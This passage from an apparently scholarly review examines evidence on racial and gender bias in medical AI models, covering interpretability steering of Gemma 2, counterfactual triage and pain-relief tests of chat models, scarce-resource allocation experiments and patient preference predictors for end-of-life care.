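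The findings also overlap, since Soetan compared Black men and Black women against the same frequencies. The claim that all 17 remained significant after correction for multiple tests cannot be right. Two have p-values of 0.050, which would remain significant after the stated correction only if virtually every test had been significant. The paper mentions one test with a p-value of 0.34.

Even if every contradiction were genuine, the model would be reversing the difference in the notes, not amplifying it. If notes used "refused" twice as often for Black patients, a model that made the word four times as likely for them would amplify the difference, while one that made it less likely would reverse it. A reversal could happen because a masked model can learn to connect "black" with "refused" only from passages that contain both words, and most notes about Black patients never state their race.

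Amplification does occur in other models. About 38% of American adults with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, are African American. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* reports that 69% of the sarcoidosis patients generated by OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, were Black.

### Locating race inside a model

Ahsan and Wallace looked for racial information in the internal calculations of two sizes of Gemma 2, a general-purpose chat model from Google. Their results therefore show how Gemma 2 processes clinical notes, not what a model learns from training on them.

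At each word, Gemma 2 computes a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, here about 16,000 numbers, most of them zero. Each number, called a feature, tends to be nonzero only for a particular kind of content. Ahsan and Wallace ran discharge summaries through the models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White.

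In both models, the feature that best predicted race responded to "African-American". On its own, it predicted race with a ranking accuracy of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

Ahsan and Wallace then raised the feature's value artificially, a technique called steering, while the models judged whether 500 patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed its influence.

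These figures probably overstate the effect of race. The feature also responds to violence and prison, so raising it may have introduced those ideas along with the patient's race. In addition, Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of steering partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. A better comparison would state the patient's race in the text without changing the model's internal calculations.

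*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* tests two ways of giving OLMo a patient's race when asking whether a patient with anxiety is at risk of depression. When the researchers inserted racial information into the model's internal calculations, it judged patients to be at risk 8.3 percentage points more often if the inserted race was Black rather than White. The gap was 4.3 points when they stated the patient's race instead.

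Ahsan and Wallace also tried switching the racial feature off. When the smaller Gemma model generated patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. This fell to 46% with the feature off, and to 64% with a prompt to avoid stereotypes. But in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a disease from notes, switching off seven or nine racial features changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. An instruction to ignore race worked better in most of these tasks, though it overcorrected in one.

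The two sizes of Gemma also showed opposite racial disparities in pain relief. In the same cases, the smaller model's odds of approving a painkiller were about 19% higher for Black patients than for White patients, while the larger model's were about 18% lower. A finding about one model may therefore not apply even to a larger version of it.

The effect may be weak in realistic tasks partly because racial information is spread across many features that also carry medical information. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes an extreme case of this in mortgage decisions. Steering showed that racial information affected a model's decisions, but sparse autoencoders found no racial features, so an audit that used only autoencoders would have wrongly cleared the model.

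### Models trained on coded records

Some newer models learn from the coded entries in hospital records instead of the notes. Developers convert each patient's history into a sequence of codes for admissions, test results, drugs and other events. They then train the model to predict the next code, much as a chat model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk, the model generates many continuations of the record. If the patient dies in 20 of 100 continuations, the estimated risk of death is 20%.

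*Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (2025) applied this method to the records of about 300,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Comet, the model in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), is far larger. According to *TWICE* (2026), Comet's developers trained it on the records of 118 million patients from 310 health systems, so it doesn't depend on the practices of one Boston hospital.

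Comet's developers compared its accuracy across demographic groups on five tasks. The MIMIC-IV paper suggests that its model's consistency across populations could help reduce disparities in accuracy. But a model that predicts DNR orders with equal accuracy for every group will still reproduce any disparity in the orders it was trained on.

These models would make it much easier to test whether a patient's recorded race affects a model's predictions of DNR orders. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes a model whose 1,344 codes include "DNR", "full code" and seven categories of race. A researcher could change only the race code in a patient's record, generate a thousand continuations of each version and count how many contain a DNR order. However, the test would miss the influence of any other clues to race in the record, like those Adam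 and colleagues found in redacted notes.

It would be riskier to use such a model to predict how a DNR order would affect a patient. *TWICE* explains that researchers can add a treatment to a record and generate what follows, but this assumes the record captures why doctors gave the treatment. Otherwise, a model may predict that a drug for raising blood pressure will lower it, because the patients who receive it already have low blood pressure. Similarly, adding a DNR order would probably raise a patient's predicted risk of death, whether or not the order led staff to withhold other care.

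## Tests of chat models on triage, diagnosis and pain relief

Researchers can run counterfactual tests on chat models much as they do on clinicians, changing only the patient's stated identity, for example from "a 38-year-old White man" to "a 38-year-old Black woman". A doctor who saw both versions might guess the purpose, but a model normally starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones, so researchers can show it every version of every case.

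A chat model's output is partly random, so its advice may change even when the prompt stays the same. The noise floor is how often this happens. If the advice changes in 10% of cases when researchers change the patient's race, but also in 10% when they repeat the same prompt, the 10% is not evidence that race affects the advice.

### Measuring the noise floor

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran 16 invented emergency cases ten times each through a model that the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. They kept the patient's identity the same and compared every pair of runs. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for transfer to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, a question that the prompt left vague. Across six models, the noise floor (the rate of disagreement between identical runs) ranged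 from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted it.

Subtracting the noise floor from the rate of changed answers does not measure the effect of race. For example, a model might recommend an opioid for the same case in 20% of runs when the patient is White and 30% when the patient is Black.

| Two runs compared | How often the answers differ |
|---|---|
| White patient, twice | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% |
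| Black patient, twice | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% |
| White patient, then Black patient | (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 38% |

The average of the two noise floors is 37%, so changing the patient's race adds only one percentage point. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the increase always equals the square of the gap in probabilities, here 0.1² = 0.01. A ten-point gap in treatment, which is larger than the gap in opioid prescribing in American emergency departments, would be almost indistinguishable from noise.

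The direction of the changes is more informative. In this example, only the Black patient gets the opioid in 24% of mixed pairs, and only the White patient gets it in 14%. If race had no effect, the two figures would be equal. This comparison can still miss a bias that favours Black patients in some cases and White patients in others.

### Stereotyped patients in invented cases

Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on diagnosis, treatment plans and judgements about patients, but later researchers have often cited their study for the stereotyped cases GPT-4 wrote when asked to invent patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the case-writing test with two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They used ten prompts for each of 18 conditions and ran each prompt 100 times per model,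 for a total of 36,000 cases.

The newer models did no better than GPT-4. For the median condition, the share of Black patients exceeded that in American health statistics by 44 percentage points for o3-mini, 31 for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for GPT-4. Both newer models also tended to exaggerate the share of whichever sex has a condition more often. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier study and did not rerun that model, so the comparison is approximate.

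Stereotyped case-writing is a different fault from unequal treatment. A model could make nearly all its sarcoidosis patients Black and still recommend the same drug for a Black and a White patient with the disease. Each prompt was for one patient, not a representative group of 100. If a model always chose the group it most strongly associated with sarcoidosis, all 100 patients would be Black, although most American adults with the disease are not. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of 20 cases, the reasoning included the phrase "more prevalent in" certain groups but no actual figures.

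The stereotypes could still do harm if medical students learned from these cases and were then slow to suspect sarcoidosis in a White patient. A model might make the same mistake, but only a test of diagnosis would show whether it does. Young and Matthews describe two such tests that used exam-style questions. In one, the accuracy of 12 models differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. In the other, adding a description of the patient's identity changed 20.3% of answers across six models. The 20.3% means little unless we know how often those models change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Two of the six models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested changed more than 20% of their decisions with no change to the prompt.

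### Thirty-two versions of each emergency patient

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, published a much larger counterfactual test in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The versions differed in the patient's race, income, housing, sexuality and gender identity, and one version left them all out.

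The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental-health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025). The models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients.

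The racial differences were much smaller, at least in an earlier version of the study with 500 cases. That preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), found that the nine models, taken together, rated Black patients as urgent about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than patients with no stated identity. The increase was similar for Native American, homeless and transgender patients. Only two of the nine models individually showed a significant difference in urgency. By contrast, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental-health assessment if the patient was homeless.

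The pattern for race is the reverse of what has happened in American emergency departments. Young and Matthews cite a matched comparison in which staff rated Black patients as less urgent than White patients and made them wait longer. The extra urgency may not benefit patients, because invasive treatment has risks and an unneeded psychiatric assessment can distract staff from a physical illness. The pattern for income is closer to ordinary healthcare, where richer patients get more tests.

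Omar and colleagues also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that the totals can stay the same while many individual answers change. That is a serious problem for a study that counts changed answers. It is less serious for Omar and colleagues' study, which compared averages over hundreds of cases, because random changes largely cancel out in an average.

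### Women and men at triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models for sex differences in triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They took cases from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, gave the patients invented names and made a second version of each case with the gender and first name changed. The models rated both versions on the standard American five-level scale. Across 9,346 pairs, the two versions received different levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model.

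The researchers measured the noise floor for only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, by running 500 cases twice. Two pairs of answers differed (0.4%). Another part of the study gives a rough estimate for the other models. There, the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions, which should have made the two prompts practically identical, so most of the remaining changes must be noise.

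| Model | Level changed after gender swap | Level changed with name, age and gender removed | Women rated less urgent, for each man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Nemotron's 43.8% therefore seems to reflect instability rather than sensitivity to gender. Removing details may have made the models less certain, so the third column could overstate the noise in the original test. DeepSeek's answers changed no more often than the noise would predict, but it rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male version. Noise should affect both sexes equally, so this is good evidence of a bias against women.

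The net effect was modest. DeepSeek's figures imply that it rated the woman less urgent in about 8 of every 100 pairs and the man less urgent in about 4, a difference of about 4 per 100. For Gemini, the difference was just under 2 per 100. But DeepSeek's bias was concentrated in chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

Across all complaints, Gemini's bias against women was strongest over the age of 65 and absent under 45. Women with chest pain are less likely than men to have a blocked artery, but this does not justify Gemini's lower ratings for them well, because women's risk of heart disease moves closer to men's as they age. The study does not establish which rating was medically correct, so some of the changes may have corrected a rating that was too high for the man.

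DeepSeek would have passed a common fairness check, a form of calibration. Among patients it placed at the same level, the hospital's actual admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But a model can be well calibrated for both sexes and still rate the same patient differently depending on whether the patient is described as a man or a woman.

Bias of this kind can also come directly from human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a language model to imitate triage decisions in French hospital records, then changed the patients' gender. The model's ratings differed consistently by sex, and did so again in the Boston records. Young and Matthews cite an estimate from Bordeaux that such a model gave the female version of a patient a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often. The study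 used the model to detect bias in nurses' recorded decisions, but a hospital that used it for triage would reproduce that bias.

### Pain relief

The most extensive test of pain relief, which Young and Matthews ran in November 2026, covered 17 models in 24 configurations, as some models were tested with different settings. The models assessed six acute-pain cases, and most also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). In half the test the prompt stated race and sex, and in the other half it signalled them through a name. Young and Matthews compared every other identity with a White man with the same condition.

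None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, 25 were significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 69 such results if the tests were independent, but the tests overlapped.

Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence, which requires the whole confidence interval around a difference to lie within a range considered too small to matter. All the differences in pain ratings fell within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 fell within a quarter of a point. By comparison, in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, trainees with more false beliefs about race rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's.

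The results for opioids are less conclusive. The study of the first four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points on the six acute-pain cases. The 50 clinician-written cases narrowed this range considerably, but only 170 of the 238 differences in whether a model offered an opioid were shown to be within 5 points. Some models could therefore still have a gap as large as the 8 points found in American emergency departments. The 50 cases were also fairly easy, since an opioid was the expected answer in all of them. Cases in which a doctor might reasonably refuse one would be a harder test.

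A less strict correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all in favour of Black patients. Most were tiny differences in pain ratings. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning switched on, offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. If that result holds up, the gap is in the opposite direction to the human disparity and slightly larger. Differences between women and men had no consistent direction.

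The choice of model affected opioid recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White men, Gemma 3 recommended the higher dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 in 93%. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 running on a local computer recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points less often than a fuller copy on a commercial server. The results of a bias test on one copy may therefore not apply to the copy a hospital's doctors will use.

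In a pilot, the researchers had included the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of responses. A model that copies the score cannot underrate anyone's pain, so tests that include the score may miss a bias that would appear when staff have not recorded one.

### Names, dialect and loaded sentences

Young and Matthews used names because developers train chat models to be careful about race, so an explicit label might conceal a bias that names would reveal. The names revealed no such bias. Most configurations rated Black patients' pain very slightly higher than White patients' with either kind of cue.

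Names create problems because they also suggest age, class and region. Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The other patients' pain ratings were 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. A study with one name per group could have reported the effect of a single name as racial bias.

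The triage study had similar results. Replacing a patient's name with another associated with the same race and sex, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed Gemini-3-Flash's triage level in 18.5% of cases. Changing both name and gender did so in only 11.7%, a difference with no obvious explanation. For DeepSeek, changing only the name had no clear directional effect, but changing only the gender words still disadvantaged women by a ratio of 1.57.

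Writing style may reveal more than a name does. Young and Matthews did not test dialect themselves, but they cite research outside medicine in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Dialect would matter most for chatbots that patients write to directly.

Stigmatising sentences, such as "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'", have a clearer effect. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the models recommended less intensive care as the researchers added more of these sentences. The models also gave more negative answers to a questionnaire that measures doctors' attitudes, with items on respect for the patient and the likelihood of exaggeration. In another triage study that Young and Matthews describe, Jarrett and colleagues found harmful changes in priority when a record mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race,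 language or insurance.

### A consumer health chatbot

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, a service that the public uses without a doctor. They wrote as patients and asked how urgently they should seek care. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of it.

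In clear cases that needed prompt attention, the advice was not urgent enough in 17.0% of responses to Black patients and 14.3% of responses to patients whose race was not stated. The researchers treated the second group as White, but a prompt that omits race is not quite the same as one that says "White". The figures for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%. Neither difference was significant, but the odds ratio of 1.96 has a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the study could have missed a large bias and is not evidence that the chatbot treats everyone equally.

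The chatbot's more obvious problem, which affected all groups, was failing to send patients to an emergency department. It did this in 33 of 64 responses about two worsening emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes.

### Why the findings conflict

Newer models may be less biased. Young and Matthews note that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and gender, whereas a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found no effect of either. But a model's age does not fully explain the differences, since Gemini-3-Flash rated women less urgent at triage, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear sex difference in pain relief. The latest results also do not cover the most capable systems, because the commercial models in the pain study were smaller, cheaper ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

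Differences in task probably explain more of the conflict. The strongest evidence of bias against women concerns chest pain, which was not among the six acute-pain cases. The form of the question also matters. Young and Matthews cite an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' apparent identity. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, also found that the type and size of bias varied by task, and that Qwen's answers indicated that women needed less pain medication than men.

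Some of the conflict between these studies is only apparent, because their sample sizes differ greatly. Omar and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of responses, enough to detect an average difference in urgency of less than two percentage points for Black patients. Young and Matthews had 150 pairs of responses for each comparison on the clinician-written cases, far too few to detect a difference that small in opioid decisions. If the models had simply copied the human disparity in pain relief, one would expect them to give Black patients less care, but neither study found that they generally did.

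### Prompts and training as remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to ignore the patient's identity. In Omar and colleagues' published study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Results were less encouraging in the triage study, where a fairness instruction lowered Gemini's ratio of women to men rated less urgent from 1.34 to 1.10 but barely changed DeepSeek's (2.15 to 2.12). With GPT-4.1-Nano, the instruction overcorrected and put men at a disadvantage, and the share of changed answers rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

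Hiding the patient's name, age and gender removed DeepSeek's bias against women at triage, but made its ratings less accurate. Age and sex are often medically relevant, so a hospital could not safely hide them in every case. Pregnancy is one example, and the researchers had to leave it out of their test.

Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce bias. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it partly reduced the effect of stigmatising sentences. In the triage study, it lowered all five models' agreement with the hospital's own ratings. With this prompting, Gemini rated women and men almost equally, but only because it placed 93% of all patients in the most urgent category.

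When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority answer from five runs, their main model's noise floor fell by 39%. Using majority answers would make a patient's treatment depend less on chance, but it would not remove a consistent bias and could strengthen one. If a model recommends an opioid in 60% of runs for a White patient and 40% for a Black patient, a majority of five runs will recommend an opioid about 68% of the time for the White patient and 32% for the Black patient.

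In preference training, developers mark one of two answers as better and adjust the model itself to make that answer more likely. To reduce racial bias, they could favour the answer that stays the same when the patient's race changes. Young and Matthews mention a 2024 proposal by Poulain and colleagues to train medical models this way. They suspect that the similar training developers already give chat models explains why the newer ones show less bias in pain relief, but they did not test this. Comparing one model before and after the training would be more convincing than comparing GPT-3 with its successors, which differ in many other ways. The training examples would also need to vary names, dialect and stigmatising phrases, because a model that has learned to disregard the word "Black" may still respond to these.

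## Tests of chat models on end-of-life care and scarce resources

No published study appears to have tested whether a chat model's recommendation about a DNR order changes when only the seriously ill patient's race or gender is changed. The closest experiments test models on questions about palliative care or have them choose which of two patients gets a scarce service. Another experiment tests whether a model's advice changes when patients say what they want. Researchers are also developing software to predict whether an unconscious patient would want CPR.

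### Loaded questions about dying patients

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with two sets of prompts, together called the Palliative Care Adversarial Dataset. The first set has 100 provocative questions, many with a false premise, such as why all Black patients want to go to hospital when they die. The second has 84 pairs of short cases that differ only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. In one pair, a doctor asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain. The patient is 30 in one version and 90 in the other.

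Three palliative care doctors rated every answer. Across all their ratings, the bias rate was 33% for the provocative questions and 26% for the paired cases. But the raters often disagreed. At least two of them saw bias in only 15% of the pairs (about 13 of 84), while at least one saw it in 57% (about 48). On provocative questions about ethnicity alone, one rater marked 60% of the answers as biased, another 30% and the third 15%. Akhras and colleagues suggest that the raters may have had different views of what counts as bias, in which case the pooled rates depend heavily on who did the rating.

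The most common fault in answers to the provocative questions was failing to challenge the premise, which made up 47% of the faults the raters marked. A model that explains why Black patients often die in hospital, without disputing a question's claim that all of them do, has answered badly but has not recommended different care for anyone. The paired cases are closer to a counterfactual test, and the most common fault in those answers was advice that could lead doctors to withhold something from one of the patients. The raters thought that the ideal answers were the same for 91% of the pairs. Some differences between paired answers may still be medically appropriate, since a frail 90-year-old often needs a lower starting dose of opioids than a 30-year-old.

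For pairs that differed only in ethnicity, the pooled bias rate was 34%, not significantly different from the rates for age and diagnosis. The researchers set GPT-4o to give its most probable answer, which reduces random variation, but they did not measure how much trivial changes to the wording affected its answers. They also did not vary gender, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. The study is therefore better evidence that an older model accepted stereotypes about dying patients than evidence that current models would treat Black and White patients differently.

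### Choosing between two patients

*Inherent Bias in Large Language Models* (Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 played doctors who could save only one patient. The patients had similar chances of survival, and the researchers ran each of 13 questions 1,000 times. When the prompt did not describe the doctor, GPT-4 favoured patients who were White, male or young. When the prompt described the doctor, the simulated doctors usually favoured patients like themselves. Democratic doctors also favoured Black and female patients, while Republican doctors favoured White and male ones. These results partly reflect GPT-4's predictions of how such doctors would behave, which are different from the advice it would give a real doctor.

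A later model showed the opposite preference. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, tested a GPT-5 chat model in October 2025 on seven scenarios in which two patients competed for one service. The services, none of which was life support, included home monitoring, social work, a faster specialist appointment and financial help from a hospital foundation.

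The researchers made 8,748 patient profiles from every combination of eight traits, including race, gender, age, occupation and donations to the hospital. They paired the profiles in each scenario, for 30,618 comparisons in all. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and required it to choose one and give each a priority score from 0 to 100.

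After adjustment for both patients' other traits, the model's odds of choosing a Black patient were 8.07 times its odds of choosing a White patient. Its odds of choosing a woman were 2.35 times its odds of choosing a man. Both preferences appeared in all seven scenarios.

These ratios are easy to misread because the model also chose the patient listed first in 76.6% of comparisons. Suppose it chose the first of two identical White men 94% of the time. If the second man were Black instead, his odds of being chosen would be 8.07 times as high, rising from 0.064 (6 ÷ 94) to 0.52, a probability of 34%.

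| Position in the prompt | Chance of choosing a White man over an identical White man | Chance of choosing a Black man over an otherwise identical White man |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 99% |
| Second | 6% | 34% |
| Average | 50% | 67% |

The 94% is invented, but it gives an average close to the real one. Gandhi and Balas estimate that, averaged over both positions, the model would choose a Black patient over an otherwise identical White patient 66.3% of the time, and a woman over an otherwise identical man 56.8% of the time. Patient order mattered less in the actual comparisons than in this example because the patients differed in at least two traits, and those differences often outweighed the effect of order.

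The model was also less likely to choose patients with high status. A prestigious job lowered a patient's chance of being chosen by 19.5 percentage points compared with hourly work, and being a major donor lowered it by 18.0 points compared with giving nothing. But the model did not always favour the worse-off patient. It chose unemployed people slightly less often than hourly workers, and 90-year-olds less often than 60-year-olds, although the prompt ruled out any difference in prognosis.

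Results for allocating donated kidneys are less consistent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), models chose which candidates should receive a kidney. Without medical details, GPT and Claude chose women and ethnic minority candidates more often than their share of the candidate list would predict, while Gemini chose men more often. With medical details, all the models chose men and women in closer proportion to their shares, but Gemini over-selected minority candidates. A group's share of the list is an imperfect standard of fairness because its members may be sicker or better matched to a particular kidney.

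Which patients a model favours can also depend on the type of service. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) had models schedule medical appointments and showed each pair of patients in both orders to cancel any preference for the one listed first. Most models favoured cisgender patients for prostate care, but the preference shifted towards transgender patients for mental-health appointments.

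### Letting the model choose at random

Gandhi and Balas did not let the model declare a tie or recommend a lottery. They acknowledge that this probably exaggerated the effects of race and gender, because a model forced to choose between two equal patients can base its choice only on irrelevant details.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations on cases where two patients needed the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney transplant, and one had a harmful habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking. The models could choose either patient or decide randomly, and most configurations decided randomly nearly every time. Models with reasoning switched on chose the patient without the habit in 9.4% of responses, and models without it did so in 24.7%. In an earlier study of people, 67.6% chose that patient.

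The models held patients about as responsible for the habit as people did, but rated it more unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for people). Some models differed, including Llama-4-Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the habit.

This result seems to conflict with *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which Hosseini and colleagues say found that models rarely chose to flip a coin in a similar setting. The wording does not explain the conflict, because Hosseini and colleagues got the same result when they reworded their random option as a coin flip. They think the results differ because their own two patients were identical except for one trait, which the models declined to act on.

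Race may be another such trait. If so, adding an option to choose at random to Gandhi and Balas's experiment would shrink the racial gap, perhaps to almost nothing, but nobody appears to have tried this. The priority scores suggest that some gap would remain, because the model could have given both patients the same score but scored Black patients 12.9 points higher than White patients and women 6.1 points higher than men. But the model gave these scores along with a forced choice and nearly always scored the chosen patient higher, so it may have set the scores only to justify its choice.

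### A correction or a new bias

One can defend the preference for Black patients as a correction. Black patients in America receive less pain relief and fewer heart procedures than White patients, and extra priority for other services might partly make up for this. Gandhi and Balas point out that some ethical theories give priority to the worst off and could justify part of the pattern. The argument is strongest for services such as social work, where patients with equal clinical need may have different amounts of help at home.

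The main objection is that a White patient with the same need loses the place because of race. Race is also a crude measure of disadvantage, and a hospital that wanted to help people with little money or support could ask about those directly. Gandhi and Balas are most concerned that the model's preference is undisclosed, so nobody can review or challenge it. This should worry even people who want to give priority to disadvantaged groups, because the shift of 16 percentage points is not tied to any measured gap in these services. The reversal looks more like a new bias than a correction, though a hospital could openly adopt a policy with a similar aim.

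It is unclear which direction a correction for racial disparities in end-of-life care should take. Black patients in America receive more intensive treatment before they die, and have fewer DNR orders, than White patients. Giving Black patients priority for intensive care would widen the treatment gap, while recommending more DNR orders for them would narrow the gap in orders but could override the wishes of patients who want CPR. In allocation tests a model chooses between patients, whereas a DNR decision concerns one patient, so a model's preferences in those tests may not predict its DNR recommendations.

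The cause of the reversal is unknown. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) describes how developers train models to suppress overt stereotypes, and that training may have overcorrected. But Gandhi and Balas tested only the finished model, and they caution against attributing the reversal to this training in particular.

### When the patient says what they want

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) varied patients' stated preferences instead of their identities. It used two cases, a patient having chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort, and added statements such as one that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Four models each answered 13 versions of each case, for 104 responses, and rated how aggressive each of their own recommendations was from 1 to 5.

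The models acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, which is 4 points, but he reached that figure by dividing by 4 twice. The correct range is 13% to 27%.

Even those percentages understate how responsive the models were, because a model can shift by 4 points only if it starts at one end of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 when the patient expressed no preference, so it could move by at most 2 points in either direction, and its average shift of 1.1 was more than half of that. It always moved in the expected direction, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only 62.5% of the time. Some preferences, such as wanting more say in decisions, gave the models little reason to recommend more or less aggressive treatment.

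The models' ratings differed substantially before patients expressed any preference. GPT-5.2's average starting rating was 3.5, compared with 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. A patient who states no preference may therefore get more aggressive advice from one model than from another. However, the models assigned the ratings themselves, and no doctor checked whether a 4 described more aggressive care than a 2.

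Basu also tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. Making it score each treatment against several criteria raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%. Neither result is reliable, because each change was tested with only 13 responses.

The experiment did not vary the patient's race or gender, so it cannot show whether a model follows a Black patient's wishes as closely as a White patient's. That matters because, in Loggers and colleagues' cancer study, wanting intensive care increased the odds of receiving it by a smaller amount for Black patients than for White patients. A model could give all patients the same advice when the prompt omits their wishes and still reproduce that difference when the prompt includes them.

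### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

A patient preference predictor is software that estimates what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people and predicting a patient's wishes from traits including age, gender, ethnicity and religion. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains critics' objection that this threatens a patient's autonomy, because the decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations with race or age.

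*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested three such predictors for CPR, none of them chat models, using survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used only demographic traits, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more detail about personal preferences. Their accuracy in predicting whether a person would want CPR reached 70.6%, and all three predicted this better than the person's partner did.

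An average like this can hide a serious difference between groups. In a survey that Barnato recalled, about 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients would accept a ventilator to live longer. A predictor that answered "no" for everyone would be right for about 70% of Black patients and 80% of White patients. Following its predictions would deny a ventilator to every patient who wanted one, and Black patients would be overrepresented among them even though the predictor didn't use race.

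Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that software trained on hospital records could learn that being Black predicts not wanting a DNR order. Requiring it to recommend orders at equal rates would not solve the problem, because some of the difference may reflect what patients want. Ahmad also considers a wrongly recommended order worse than a missed one, because the first may lead to a patient's death, while doctors or relatives can still review the second. But if they don't do so before the patient's heart stops, the patient may receive CPR they had hoped to avoid.

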